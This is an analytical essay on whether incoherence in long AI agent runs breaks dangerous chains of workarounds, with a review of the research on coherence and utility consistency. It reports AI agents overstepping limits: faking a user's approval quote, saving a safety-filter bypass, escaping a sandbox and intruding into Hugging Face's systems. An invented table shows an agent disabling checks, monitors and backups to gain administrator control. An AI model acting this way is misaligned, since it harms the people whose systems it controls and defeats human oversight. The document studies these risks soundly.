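# Incoherence and derailment as a brake on dangerous chains of actions in long AI agent runs

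## Long agent runs, chains of workarounds and the brake argument

An AI agent is an AI model that works on a task by taking actions with tools, such as a web browser, an email account, a company database or a command line, getting the results and acting again. A step is one action and its result, and a run is one attempt at one task, from first action to last. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent can change things outside the model. An agent tidying a mailbox, for example, moves messages and perhaps deletes some, and some of those changes are hard to undo.

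Most stretches of agent work are short. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on use of the company's programming agent Claude Code, put the median time between the agent's starting work and its next stop at around 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between autumn 2025 and January 2026. By November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) had reported a far longer run, in which the company's new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem (wrote it out so that a computer can check every line) in 30 hours. That figure comes from a product launch and isn't directly comparable with those from everyday use, but runs of that length do now exist.

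An agent meets obstacles during a long run, nearly all of them routine. It may lack access to a folder, use up the day's computing quota, or fail an automatic check. When Anthropic classified why Claude Code stops on its own, 12% of the stops were requests for missing credentials, tokens or access, and another 11% were requests for approval before an action. Users would usually want the agent to stop and ask, but it may instead try a workaround, which is an action that gets past an obstacle in a way the user did not intend or permit.

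Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives a clear example from inside the company. A check required the user's explicit approval before a deletion. To get the computing power that the deletion would free, the model passed the check with a made-up quotation from the user.

Estimates of how often this happens differ widely because they count different things. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping, each with a legitimate way to finish the task. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2%. More reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low effort, 19.1% at high). Ordinary pressures in the task led to more overstepping than malicious instructions planted in the agent's path (23.5% against 17.6%). However,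 Zhang and colleagues chose situations that invite overstepping, and their count includes actions that bypassed no obstacle, such as deleting emails when the user had only asked for suggestions. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of Fable 5.1, workarounds turned up in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model output, and a long run contains a great many, so the share of runs with a workaround must be higher. The true rate for ordinary office work probably lies somewhere in the wide range between the two figures.

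### How workarounds link up without a plan

A workaround chain is a series of workarounds in one run, each of which depends on the one before. The chain can form without anyone, including the agent, planning it. This only requires that the agent tends to look for another way when the first fails, and that getting past one obstacle lets it do more than it could before.

The habit has an older description in AI safety writing. *Nearest unblocked strategy* considers the case where designers forbid an AI system some bad behaviour, but the system still searches for whatever best meets its original criterion. It tends to settle on the most similar option that the ban doesn't cover, and when the designers extend the ban, the same thing happens again. This depends on the domain having too many similar options to list. A designer can ban the centre square in tic-tac-toe because no other square is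 almost the centre, but a company's computer systems offer far more options. The essay is about designers who patch an AI system's goals over months or years, but the same reasoning applies to a single afternoon's run in which a locked folder, rather than a ban, blocks the agent. The agent doesn't need foresight to find a workaround, as long as it keeps searching after it is blocked.

Current agents seem to fit that picture. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI systems that, on difficult tasks, use access keys they shouldn't or change settings they were not supposed to touch. It attributes related misbehaviour, such as cheating and overselling, to a jumble of drives and heuristics that did well in training, and doubts that coherent misaligned goals are the cause. For workarounds, the essay relies on other people's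 reports, because its author had seen only some of them in his own use. Anthropic's monitoring is consistent with this view, since the workarounds it caught served the user's task and not an independent goal of the model's.

Agents usually start with more permissions than their task requires. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) attributes this to companies granting technical permissions by role, since roles are coarse and change slowly, while the tasks people give agents change by the hour. The system therefore won't stop an agent from doing many things that nobody asked it to do. Some workarounds further expand what an agent can do. In another case from Anthropic's system card, a safety filter outage was holding up the work, and a near-final version of Fable 5.1 wrote a workaround that would also bypass the filter in future outages and saved it for later use.

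### An office agent publishes a report

In an invented example, a manager asks an office agent to publish a finished report on the company's website by the evening. At the start, the agent can only read shared files and submit pages for publication.

| | What blocks the task | What the agent does | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The report needs a figure from a closed folder | Uses a colleague's login that it came across in shared notes | Act as the colleague |
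| 2 | The agent's computing quota runs out | As the colleague, moves the work to the team's account | Change the team's publishing settings |
| 3 | An automatic check rejects the report | Switches the check off for the team's pages | Edit any team page, including the list of approvers |
| 4 | The person who must sign off is on leave | Adds itself to the list of approvers | Approve requests, including requests for access |
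| 5 | The web server is full, and only administrators can clear space | Approves its own request to become an administrator | Run the web server and its security settings |
| 6 | A security monitor limits the agent's uploads | Exempts itself from the monitor | Act without setting off an alert |
| 7 | The agent's session will expire before the upload ends | Creates a permanent account, which would normally set off an alert | Enter systems that accept only permanent accounts |
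| 8 | The central records system keeps restoring the old web page from a backup | Takes control of that system and turns the backups off | Change or delete any record the company holds |

By the evening the report is online. The company also has no backups, no alerts, and an account that controls all its records but that no person owns. This is the seriously harmful state, because an ordinary mistake, such as a clean-up command with the wrong target, could permanently delete every client's file, and an outsider who happened to find the account would gain control of all the records.

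In each row of the table, the agent responds to whatever is blocking the report at that moment, and no row involves a wish to control the company. A hurried employee might do the first two things on a bad day, and only the whole sequence is alarming. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which looks back on OpenAI staff's use of a model for very long tasks, makes the same point about real runs, where every step can look acceptable while the steps together produce an outcome that no one would have approved.

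A broadly similar real case came to light in July 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out an intrusion into its infrastructure from start to finish, reaching internal datasets and several credentials. The agents were running on OpenAI's models. According to Fortune (2026), they were looking for the answers to a test called ExploitGym, and OpenAI said they acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". So long chains of actions with no malicious aim do occur. But ExploitGym tests hacking skill, so breaking into systems was close to the assigned task, and the case is weaker evidence about an agent whose task is to publish a report.

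### The brake argument

One weakness in the table's account of danger is that each row depends on the row above, so a single failure anywhere ends the chain. Agents do fail on long tasks. They make errors and build on them. They drift, which means that their goals or the rules they follow gradually change during the run. Some runs derail, meaning they stop making progress on the task and never recover. An agent that has lost track of the report by the fourth row has no reason to continue to the fifth.

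The brake argument is that incoherence breaks chains of workarounds before they become dangerous. It is appealing because it relies only on agents being bad at sustaining a long effort, not on their good behavior or on effective monitoring. The full argument needs five premises.

1. **Danger by this route takes a long chain.** One or two workarounds leave an agent with slightly too much access, and serious harm lies many links further on. This is false if a single workaround, or a pair, can already reach a seriously harmful state.
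2. **Long chains usually break, through compounding errors or drift.** Even if each link held nine times in ten, all eight would hold less than half the time. This is false if agents hold their links, or notice and repair their errors, reliably enough that most long chains run to the end.
3. **Broken chains do little harm.** The agent stops partway, and somebody finds a few odd settings and puts them right. This is false if half-finished chains often leave serious damage behind, for instance because the check that the agent switched off in the third row stays off.
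4. **The few chains that complete are too few to matter.** This is false if agents make so many runs that even a tiny share of completed chains adds up to serious harm, or if one completed chain is bad enough by itself.
5. **This stays true as models improve.** This is false if better models hold long runs together well enough that completed chains become common.

The argument depends on all five claims. If the first four are true, this route to harm is a minor worry today, and the fifth extends that conclusion to later models. None of them applies to a person who sets an agent to do damage, or to an agent that has a harmful aim from the start. The brake might slow those runs too, but that would be a different argument, because someone who wants what the eighth row describes can restart the agent whenever it derails.

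Premise 2 has the most research behind it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found that the longer models reason and act, the more their errors vary from one attempt to the next. They suggested that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Whether this kind of incoherence breaks chains of workarounds is a separate question. Incoherence may also help chains continue. OpenAI found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs. An agent that forgets the report will stop, but if it forgets only what the manager told it not to do, it has one less reason to stop.

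Two replies to the brake argument matter most. One is against premise 4 and rests on the number of runs. If only one run in a million got through all eight rows, a billion runs would still leave a thousand companies with an unowned account in charge of their records.

The other objection is to premise 5. The failing that breaks a harmful chain also breaks useful work, since an agent that can't get to the eighth row probably can't finish a week-long software project either. Developers therefore have a strong commercial reason to fix it. OpenAI's account includes a small example of this change. Its earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox (a closed-off environment for running an agent safely), but the long-running model often kept trying. In one run it spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could post its results on a public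 site, although its instructions were to post them only on the company's internal chat. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI paused the model, trained it to hold on to instructions for longer and added a monitor that reviews whole runs. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access. Anthropic described a similar tension in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview. It judged the model its best-aligned release so far, but also noted that the model's skill at software and security work made it more capable of working around restrictions.

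## What "incoherence" means, and which meaning the argument needs

Premise 2 of the brake argument is that long chains of workarounds usually break because agents are incoherent. People use "incoherent" for at least three different failings. An agent can have one without the others, so evidence that agents are incoherent in one sense may be irrelevant to whether a chain breaks.

In one sense, an agent is incoherent if no single stable goal explains its behaviour. A person who saves for a house, gambles the savings away and starts saving again is incoherent in this way. In decision theory, an agent is coherent in a strict sense if it meets two conditions. Given any two outcomes on a list, it prefers one or is indifferent, and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Such an agent behaves as though it used a rule, called a utility function, to give every outcome a score and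 always chose the outcome with the higher score.

Incoherence can also mean failing differently on each attempt. A model that gets a question wrong twenty times may give the same wrong answer every time, or it may give several different ones. In their 2026 experiments, Hägele and colleagues measured error-incoherence, the share of a model's error that comes from variation between attempts rather than from a consistent mistake.

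Finally, an agent has within-run coherence if it keeps the many steps of one run working towards one result. An agent that lacks it might forget halfway through why it was collecting files, or undo work it did hours earlier.

Even specialists switch between these meanings. An essay, *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, accused the 2026 paper of relying on the everyday sense of the word. One of the paper's researchers agreed that the name had caused confusion and suggested calling what the team measured "cross-sample error-consistency". The researcher added that the team hadn't studied whether the errors within a single transcript are consistent with each other, which is a different question.

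### Four test cases

| | Does one stable goal explain it? | Does it fail the same way every time? | Does it hold a long run together? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thermostat that reads two degrees too low | Yes, the set temperature | Yes, the room is always two degrees too warm | It has no long run to hold together |
| A rock | Yes, in the empty sense that "stay put" covers everything it does | Yes, it always does nothing | No |
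| A model that answers "B" to every question | Yes, in the same empty sense | Yes | No |
| An agent that picks a new aim for every run and achieves it | No | No, it misses the user's task in a different way each time | Yes |

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* uses the rock and the model with one answer to criticise the measure for giving useless objects a perfect coherence score. A commenter replied that the measure is meant for highly capable systems, so its score for a rock hardly matters. That seems a fair defence of the measure. The agent with a new aim for every run is a bigger problem for the brake argument. It looks badly incoherent by the first two tests, but in a run where its aim was to publish a report, it could get through all eight rows of the office agent's table.

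The same commenter doubted that such an agent would be stable. If it chose its aims at random, it would have to remember each choice, and if it forgot what it did yesterday, it might choose again today and end up flailing. This is a real difficulty for an agent that makes up its own aims, but ordinary office agents avoid much of it because their users give them aims in writing. One employee asks the agent to book travel and another asks it to publish a report, so the agent's work over a week serves no single goal.

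### The hot mess theory of intelligence

The machine learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed the hot mess theory in 2023 to argue against a familiar account of how AI could end in disaster. In that account, developers build machines as intelligent as the smartest people, and later far more intelligent ones, that are extremely effective at pursuing whatever goal their training gave them. If the goal is even slightly wrong, the machines do something terrible while pursuing it, such as overthrowing governments, because power helps with almost any plan. Sohl-Dickstein thought the claim about effectiveness relied on an unstated assumption that the machines would be "supercoherent", meaning much more consistent in pursuing a goal than any person or institution has ever been.

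He doubted this partly because people, apparently the most intelligent creatures on the planet, sabotage themselves all the time. Another reason was that when language models did something unexpected, they were almost never pursuing some other clear goal; the behaviour was ill-conceived and depended on small details of wording or chance. More generally, he argued that acting only to maximize one utility function is a very tight constraint, and he expected it to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more intelligent and so more complex. His theory is that agents tend to become less coherent as they become more intelligent. If that's right, failures of advanced AI should mostly resemble industrial accidents, and the incoherence should be obvious at every stage of development.

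Sohl-Dickstein ran a small survey to test the theory. The fourteen participants were researchers who had a doctorate or were working towards one, and most had done research in both neuroscience and machine learning. Four of them drew up lists of machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and human institutions, 60 entities in total. Five people, including one who had drawn up a list, sorted all 60 by intelligence, and six others sorted them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein told none of the participants his hypothesis, and every rater started from a randomly ordered list.

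The coherence raters got one question phrased in three ways: how well the pursuit of "a single fixed utility function" would explain the entity's behaviour, how well that behaviour fitted "a coherent and self-consistent set of goals", and how far the entity was from being "a hot mess of self-undermining behavior".

As the theory predicts, entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence within each category: living creatures, organisations and machine learning models. At the same rated intelligence, however, machine learning models ranked as far less coherent than living creatures. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence. Sohl-Dickstein thought the trend was strong enough to hold despite this disagreement, but it also made him suspicious of what the question had measured.

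He also acknowledged that the survey was a pilot that collected the subjective judgements of a few people with similar backgrounds, and that raters may rate a clever animal as less coherent only because its reasons are harder to see. Crows might be as coherent as sea anemones, but people understand less of what crows do. He noted that the trend could also stop holding at some level of intelligence, if a system used its intelligence to make itself more coherent, and he suggested watching for intelligence and coherence starting to rise together as a warning sign. An objective measure would have been better, such as the share of an animal's time or food that goes on things unrelated to survival and reproduction, although he admitted that this would also involve many judgement calls.

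### Less coherent and more effective

One more of his caveats matters a great deal for the brake argument. Sohl-Dickstein conceded that an agent might become less coherent and yet better at achieving its aims. He suggested that effective capability is roughly total capability multiplied by the fraction of it that the agent applies coherently:

$$\text{effective capability} \approx \text{capability} \times \text{coherent fraction}$$

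An agent with a capability of 100 that applies half of it coherently has an effective capability of 100 × 0.5 = 50. If its successor has a capability of 200 and applies only 40% of it coherently, the successor's effective capability is 200 × 0.4 = 80. The successor is less coherent but 60% more effective. When capability doubles, effectiveness drops only if the coherent fraction falls by more than half, which here means below 0.25. We can't tell from the survey whether that happens, because the raters only ranked entities and did not estimate how much they differed in capability or coherence.

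In the online discussion of the theory, one reader turned this into a general reply. The reader argued that the classic arguments about AI risk survive the objection if we replace "intelligence" with "general competence", defined as intelligence multiplied by coherence. The reader also made the commercial objection to premise 5, that agents too scattered to take over the world will also struggle in the marketplace.

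The writer Gwern replied with a parody in which an amoeba worries about a dangerous superior intelligence, the human being. In the parody's reasoning, humans are far less coherent than amoebas, so amoebas needn't expect humans to pursue any goal that is bad for them. In fact people kill huge numbers of amoebas with soap and bleach, mostly without knowing it. Gwern also gave the example of the US Congress, which ranked near the bottom for coherence but still passes laws that bind the people who ranked it. A stronger agent can do great harm to a weaker, more coherent one, deliberately or as a side effect.

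Gwern also asked how anyone would measure an agent's power without already including its trouble in staying coherent. If an agent completes ten-hour tasks half the time, that success rate already reflects its lapses and confusion, so lowering it further for incoherence would count the same problem twice.

The amoeba parody shows that a powerful agent with muddled goals can still be dangerous. It doesn't refute the brake argument, because it doesn't show how dangerous an agent would be if it could rarely finish anything. Humans may have no single stable goal, but they are good at carrying things through. Making the bleach took a long series of steps, and people kept at it until they had finished.

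Other readers objected to the survey question. Sohl-Dickstein had himself used a thermostat as an example of something unintelligent but supercoherent, and one reader pointed out that a simple reaction to a stimulus looks like the pursuit of a goal only in the narrow setting where it works. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* later distinguished between the question's phrasings. Those about a utility function and a consistent set of goals suggest something with a simple, well-defined aim, and by that standard a thermostat is more coherent than Google. The phrasing about self-undermining behaviour suggests parts that work against each other, as in a person who keeps making and dropping the same resolution. An agent with many complicated aims could do badly by the first standard and very well by the second. If some raters thought mainly of simple aims and others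 of self-sabotage, this might also explain why their rankings differed so much.

The choice of organisations also creates a statistical problem. They probably got onto the list because they are well known, and an organisation can become well known by being clever or by being well run. Among famous organisations, the cleverer ones would then tend to be less well run, even if the two qualities were unrelated among organisations in general. The reader who raised this problem thought it didn't apply to the animals and plants.

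In the 2026 discussion, another commenter suggested separating relative from absolute coherence, which is the most useful distinction for the brake argument. Relative coherence is how well an agent's parts work together compared with what small rearrangements of the same parts could achieve. Absolute coherence is the ability to put many things together at all. Google is probably less coherent in the relative sense than it was with fewer than ten employees, but it can do far more. An infant has about five possible actions and directs them rather well towards food and sleep, while an adult has thousands and wastes many opportunities.

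An office agent could be incoherent in the relative sense and still be dangerous. It might make three failed attempts for every step that works, repeat searches it has already done, and reach the eighth row of the table by evening anyway. The wasted effort protects people only if it uses up the agent's time or money, or confuses the agent so badly that it stops.

### Whether models have consistent preferences

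Experiments on language models have produced a result that looks like the opposite of the hot mess theory. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible events, from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid strike, and asked 23 models which of two events they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked about each pair they used 20 times, ten in each order, and recorded how often the model chose each event.

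They then looked for a utility function that would account for the choices, with some allowance for noise. Each event $x$ gets an average utility $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$, and the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu(x)-\mu(y)}{s}\right), \quad \text{with } s^2 = \sigma^2(x)+\sigma^2(y).$$

$\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. For example, if the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time. The test is whether utilities that fit some of a model's choices also predict the rest. If the choices had no consistent pattern, the predictions would be no better than guessing.

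Mazeika and colleagues report that the predictions were right 92.0% of the time for GPT-4o, against 50.3% for a simulated model that answered at random. Accuracy rose with general ability, with a correlation of about 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. More capable models also had fewer circular preferences, which fell below 1% of the sampled triples in the largest models. In GPT-4o and its smaller version, the rankings also held up in other languages and after long stretches of software-engineering text, the kind of material that fills an agent's context during a long run.

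These results don't strictly contradict the survey, which asked for opinions about the whole behaviour of animals, firms and machines. But they count against the idea that more intelligent models must have less consistent goals, if answers to "A or B" questions are a guide to goals. Most of the later criticism is about whether they are such a guide.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, re-examined the finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries above lives in others. When they gave the model a five-point scale with a neutral middle, it chose "no preference" for every pair of countries. On a four-point scale without the neutral option, the unequal values returned. This weakens the claim that the model has those particular values, but it does less damage to the claim that the model is consistent, since a model that is always indifferent between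 countries is also consistent. Mazeika and colleagues had also made some allowance for indifference by averaging over both orders of the options, so that a model that always says "A" counts as having no preference.

The wording of the question also makes a large difference. A reader reran the team's published code with options that spelled out who would die as well as who would be saved. GPT-4o had seemed to trade about six American lives for one Japanese life, but the new wording cut the ratio to about 1.7. The study's first author replied that the new wording describes different states of the world, but agreed that the models don't have one utility function for all contexts. That concession matters more here than the ratio, because a single stable goal should stay the same when someone rephrases the question.

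Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) examined the remaining inconsistencies more closely in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They had seven openly available models choose between jokes, between people a runaway car might hit, and between answers to two kinds of factual question. The choices formed cycles that no single ranking could produce, even with independent random noise added. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, would sacrifice a male athlete before a male executive and the executive before an old woman, but it strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman before the athlete. A mixture of several rankings, each consistent in itself, often predicted the choices better. On the car dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had almost five rankings, and Gemma 4 31B as if it had one. Chawla and colleagues don't claim to have found separate value systems inside the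 models, only that the models choose as if they were switching between several. A model that does this is rather close to the agent that picks a new aim for every run.

It is also unclear whether models act on the preferences they report. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the preference test on seven newer models and found the same consistency, with fitted utilities predicting 94.4% of the unseen choices on average. They then gave the models writing tasks, such as essays and grant abstracts, and told them that if their work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome, which the model had ranked either high or low. A panel of AI judges, which didn't know which outcome each piece was written for, preferred the work for the high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply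 urged the models to do well, the judges preferred the resulting work 76.8% of the time. The models did take some account of the sponsor, because their work got worse when the money would go to something plainly harmful.

*Utility Engineering* does contain some evidence on the other side. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still a kind of stated preference. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions substantially better than their stated preferences did. Larger models do seem to state their preferences more consistently, but this is weak evidence that they pursue anything consistently.

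### What has to fail for a chain to break

In the fourth row of the office agent's table, the person who must sign off is on leave. To get past this, the agent must still be trying to publish the report, know that it can now edit the list of approvers, and be able to make the edit. These conditions all concern a single run. Whether the agent would rather have a kayak or a horse doesn't matter, nor does whether it would have done the job the same way yesterday or will care about the website tomorrow. The brake argument therefore needs agents to fail at within-run coherence, and evidence that they have muddled goals doesn't support it.

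The chain doesn't require the agent to have a lasting goal either. Its habit of looking for another way round can be just a response to the latest error message, and the same agent may do nothing wrong on a task without obstacles. The report gives the agent a goal for one afternoon, which is long enough for it to leave the company without backups.

Variation between attempts affects how many chains reach the end, which is the subject of premise 4. Suppose a hundred copies of the agent get the same job. Some will stop at the closed folder and ask, some will get as far as switching off the automatic check, and a few might go all the way, which the variation does nothing to stop. High error-incoherence could still be a symptom of weak within-run coherence, if the differences between attempts come from small slips that build up during each run. The 2026 measurements are therefore relevant to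 premise 2, but only indirectly.

An agent may lose track of its task but keep trying to work around obstacles. It may have forgotten the report, but if the last message in its context is "access denied", it may still look for another login. The manager would consider this run derailed, yet the workarounds continue. For the brake to work, an agent that loses track of its task must also stop trying to get past obstacles, and failing to finish the report doesn't guarantee that it will.

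## The 2026 "hot mess" experiments and what they measure

Hägele and colleagues presented their experiments at the 2026 ICLR machine learning conference. They used the bias-variance decomposition, a standard tool in statistics, to separate consistent mistakes from variation between attempts.

Suppose a model attempts the same question many times. Its average attempt may be off target, which is bias. The separate attempts also scatter around that average, which is variance. If error means the average squared distance from the target, the two parts add up exactly:

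$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

An error-incoherence of 0 means the model makes the same mistake on every attempt. At 1, its attempts are correct on average, and all the error comes from variation between them. Statisticians usually apply the decomposition to many separately trained copies of a model. Hägele and colleagues instead asked one trained model each question repeatedly, at least 30 times in most experiments. For a set of questions, they divided the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

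### A single test and its pass rate

The arithmetic is simplest for SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs for an agent to fix. Automatic tests check the fixed code, and each test passes (1) or fails (0). The agent's code passes a given test in a share $p$ of runs.

- A pass is at distance 0 from the target and a failure at distance 1, so the error is $1-p$.
- The average result is $p$, so the squared bias is $(1-p)^2$.
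- The variance of a result that is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0 is $p(1-p)$.

The last two add up to $1-p$, as they should, and the ratio is

$$\text{error-incoherence} = \frac{p(1-p)}{1-p} = p.$$

On a single test, error-incoherence is the pass rate, so an agent that passes nine times in ten has an error-incoherence of 0.9. As an agent gets better at the test, its error-incoherence rises, although most people would say it had become more dependable.

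If we pick one failure at random from all the runs of many tests, error-incoherence is the chance that the same test passes in another randomly picked run. It is high if most failures are on tests that the agent usually passes, and low if most are on tests that it never passes.

Error-incoherence can therefore be 0 for an agent that derails on every attempt, even though the brake argument relies on such derailment. Hägele and colleagues stopped each run after 250 messages or one hour, and if the agent hadn't finished, they scored the code as if it were unchanged. An agent that runs out of time on all 30 attempts fails the tests of the repair every time, so its error-incoherence on them is 0 and it counts as perfectly coherent.

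On SWE-bench, each model attempted each of 500 tasks 30 times. When the researchers sorted the tasks by the average number of actions the agent took, error-incoherence rose with the number of actions, and the share of failed tests generally rose too. If every test had the same pass rate, more failures would have meant lower error-incoherence, so the result isn't a by-product of the success rate. On the longer tasks, more of the failures must have been on tests that the agent could sometimes pass.

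OpenAI's o3-mini is a partial exception. It did badly overall, and its error-incoherence started lowest and rose most steeply. It also completely solved a larger share of the tasks on which it took more actions, so some of the rise may simply reflect its greater success on those tasks.

### Longer reasoning, less consistent errors

The team also used two multiple-choice tests, MMLU and the graduate-level science test GPQA. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the openly available Qwen3 family. The work dates from the summer of 2025, so these are all old models. Each model attempted every question three times with each of ten different sets of worked examples, so some of the measured variance comes from changes in the prompt rather than chance inside the model.

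The researchers sorted the questions by how long the model reasoned on average, divided them into equal groups and measured error-incoherence in each group. It rose with reasoning length for every model. In the Qwen3 family, the rise was almost the same at every size, even though the larger models got more answers right.

Models reason longer on harder questions, and they got fewer of those right. A commenter in the online discussion therefore called the finding trivially obvious, arguing that harder tasks bring more mistakes and mistakes are variance. But some mistakes are bias, as when a model with a false belief about chemistry gives the same wrong answer every time. The harder questions did not expose mainly errors of that kind, though they could have.

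Hägele and colleagues tried to separate the effects of length and difficulty by splitting each question's attempts at the median reasoning length. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. They found the same on SWE-bench when they split the runs on each task by number of actions.

Another critic accepted the correlation but explained the split differently. On many questions, a short plausible argument can support only one or two of the options, while a long one can support nearly any of them. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of how the questions are built, whatever model was answering. This is a good objection to treating length as the cause, since nobody randomly assigned the lengths. It matters less for the brake argument, because a long office task also leaves room for many courses of action, and an agent's runs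 will vary whether the reason lies in the agent or in the task.

One experiment did change the length deliberately, by varying the reasoning budget, a user-set limit or effort level for how long the model thinks. Larger budgets improved accuracy and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. So extra thinking time doesn't seem to cause the inconsistency found in attempts that happen to run long. Perhaps those attempts run long because the model is already struggling. The team suspected that larger budgets help by letting the model backtrack and correct itself. They looked for signs of this by counting how often Qwen3 models wrote "Wait" while reasoning, but the results were inconclusive.

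The experiment on safety questions provides weaker evidence. Its questions were about a model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. In the multiple-choice version, error-incoherence again rose with reasoning length, but the results were noisier, and the researchers left question sets with no noticeable trend out of their charts. The open-ended version had no fixed target, so there was no bias to measure. Instead, the researchers converted each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how widely the vectors spread. With a few exceptions, the spread grew with length. In their most vivid example, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about disconnection on almost every attempt, but the researchers chose this example because its variance was among the highest in the set.

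Averaging reduces this kind of inconsistency. The team collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the group size, and the bias stayed the same. For example, if a model has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.3, its error-incoherence is 0.75. Averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.009 and the error-incoherence to about 0.09. An agent that acts in the world usually can't take an action 32 times and keep the average, but it could compare several plans before it acts.

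### Whether larger models are less consistent

The evidence on model size is much weaker than the evidence on length, and most of the dispute is about model size. Hägele and colleagues divided the MMLU questions into five groups by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them, and compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. On the easy questions, larger models had lower error-incoherence. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. Bias fell with size at about the same rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on the hardest questions, so it made up more of the remaining error. The Gemma 3 family showed a similar rise on the hardest MMLU questions, but the Llama 3 family didn't.

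In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a writer using the name RobertM accused the paper of selective emphasis. The paper's abstract singles out the settings in which larger models are more incoherent, but RobertM argued that coherence stayed the same or improved with size in most experiments. In Gemma 3's MMLU results, for instance, error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups. RobertM first wrote "almost every experiment", but softened the claim after a commenter objected.

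Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the answer depends on how one weighs the experiments. He concluded that more intelligence doesn't consistently make errors less incoherent, a modest claim that the data support. Incoherence showed a robust rise with intelligence in two of the three settings, but those were his 2023 opinion survey and an experiment with tiny models. Results were mixed in the third setting, the only one that measured actual language models.

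A later re-analysis, *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026), casts doubt on even the mixed result by examining how the measure behaves on multiple-choice questions. For these questions, the original team's main results use a different measure of error, based on logarithms of probabilities, and a different kind of average. When each attempt is a single letter, this average puts almost all its weight on the model's most common answer. If that answer is right, the bias is almost zero and every wrong answer counts as variance. Graham and colleagues invented results for nine attempts at a three-option question and scored them with the original team's code.

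| How the model answers | Attempts with the right answer | Attempts with each wrong answer | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always right | 8 | 1 and 0 | 1.000 |
| Nearly always gives the same wrong answer | 1 | 8 and 0 | 0.125 |
| Slightly favours the right answer | 4 | 3 and 2 | 0.997 |
| Spreads its answers evenly | 3 | 3 and 3 | 0.940 |

A model that is right eight times out of nine gets the worst possible score, slightly worse than one that guesses at random.

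Over a whole set of questions, error-incoherence is roughly the number of attempts that depart from the model's most common answer to each question, divided by the number of wrong attempts. Suppose a weak model answers ten questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer every time on four of them, and on each of the other six it is right eight times and wrong twice. That makes 12 departures and 52 wrong attempts, for an error-incoherence of about 0.23. A better model gives the same wrong answer every time on only one question and is wrong once on each of the other nine. That makes 9 departures and 19 wrong attempts, for an error-incoherence of about 0.47. The better model is wrong half as often on the questions it usually gets right, but its error-incoherence is about twice as high.

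Graham and colleagues then applied four ordinary measures of consistency to the original data, such as how often two attempts at the same question disagree. They used the hardest fifth of the MMLU questions, where the original paper had found error-incoherence rising. On all four measures, the largest model in each of the three families was more consistent than the smallest, and the same was true on GPQA. Larger models changed their answers less often, even where their error-incoherence went up.

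This is strong evidence against the claim that larger language models become less consistent. It weakens the finding on reasoning length much less. Accuracy fell as reasoning got longer, which tends to lower this measure, but the measure rose.

### The models trained to imitate an optimizer

The experiment with tiny models is the only one that follows errors step by step through a single run. Hägele and colleagues wrote an optimizer, a procedure that moves towards the lowest value of a function one step at a time, for a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They recorded 20,000 of its paths, each 4,096 steps long, and trained small language-style models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to predict the next step as a string of digits. Each model then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points, with every prediction feeding into the next.

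Error-incoherence rose with the number of steps at every model size. It levelled off earlier in the smaller models because, after a certain point, they could no longer follow the right path and got stuck. Larger models ended up closer to the bottom of the bowl, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that models learn the correct objective sooner than they learn to keep up a long, coherent sequence of actions.

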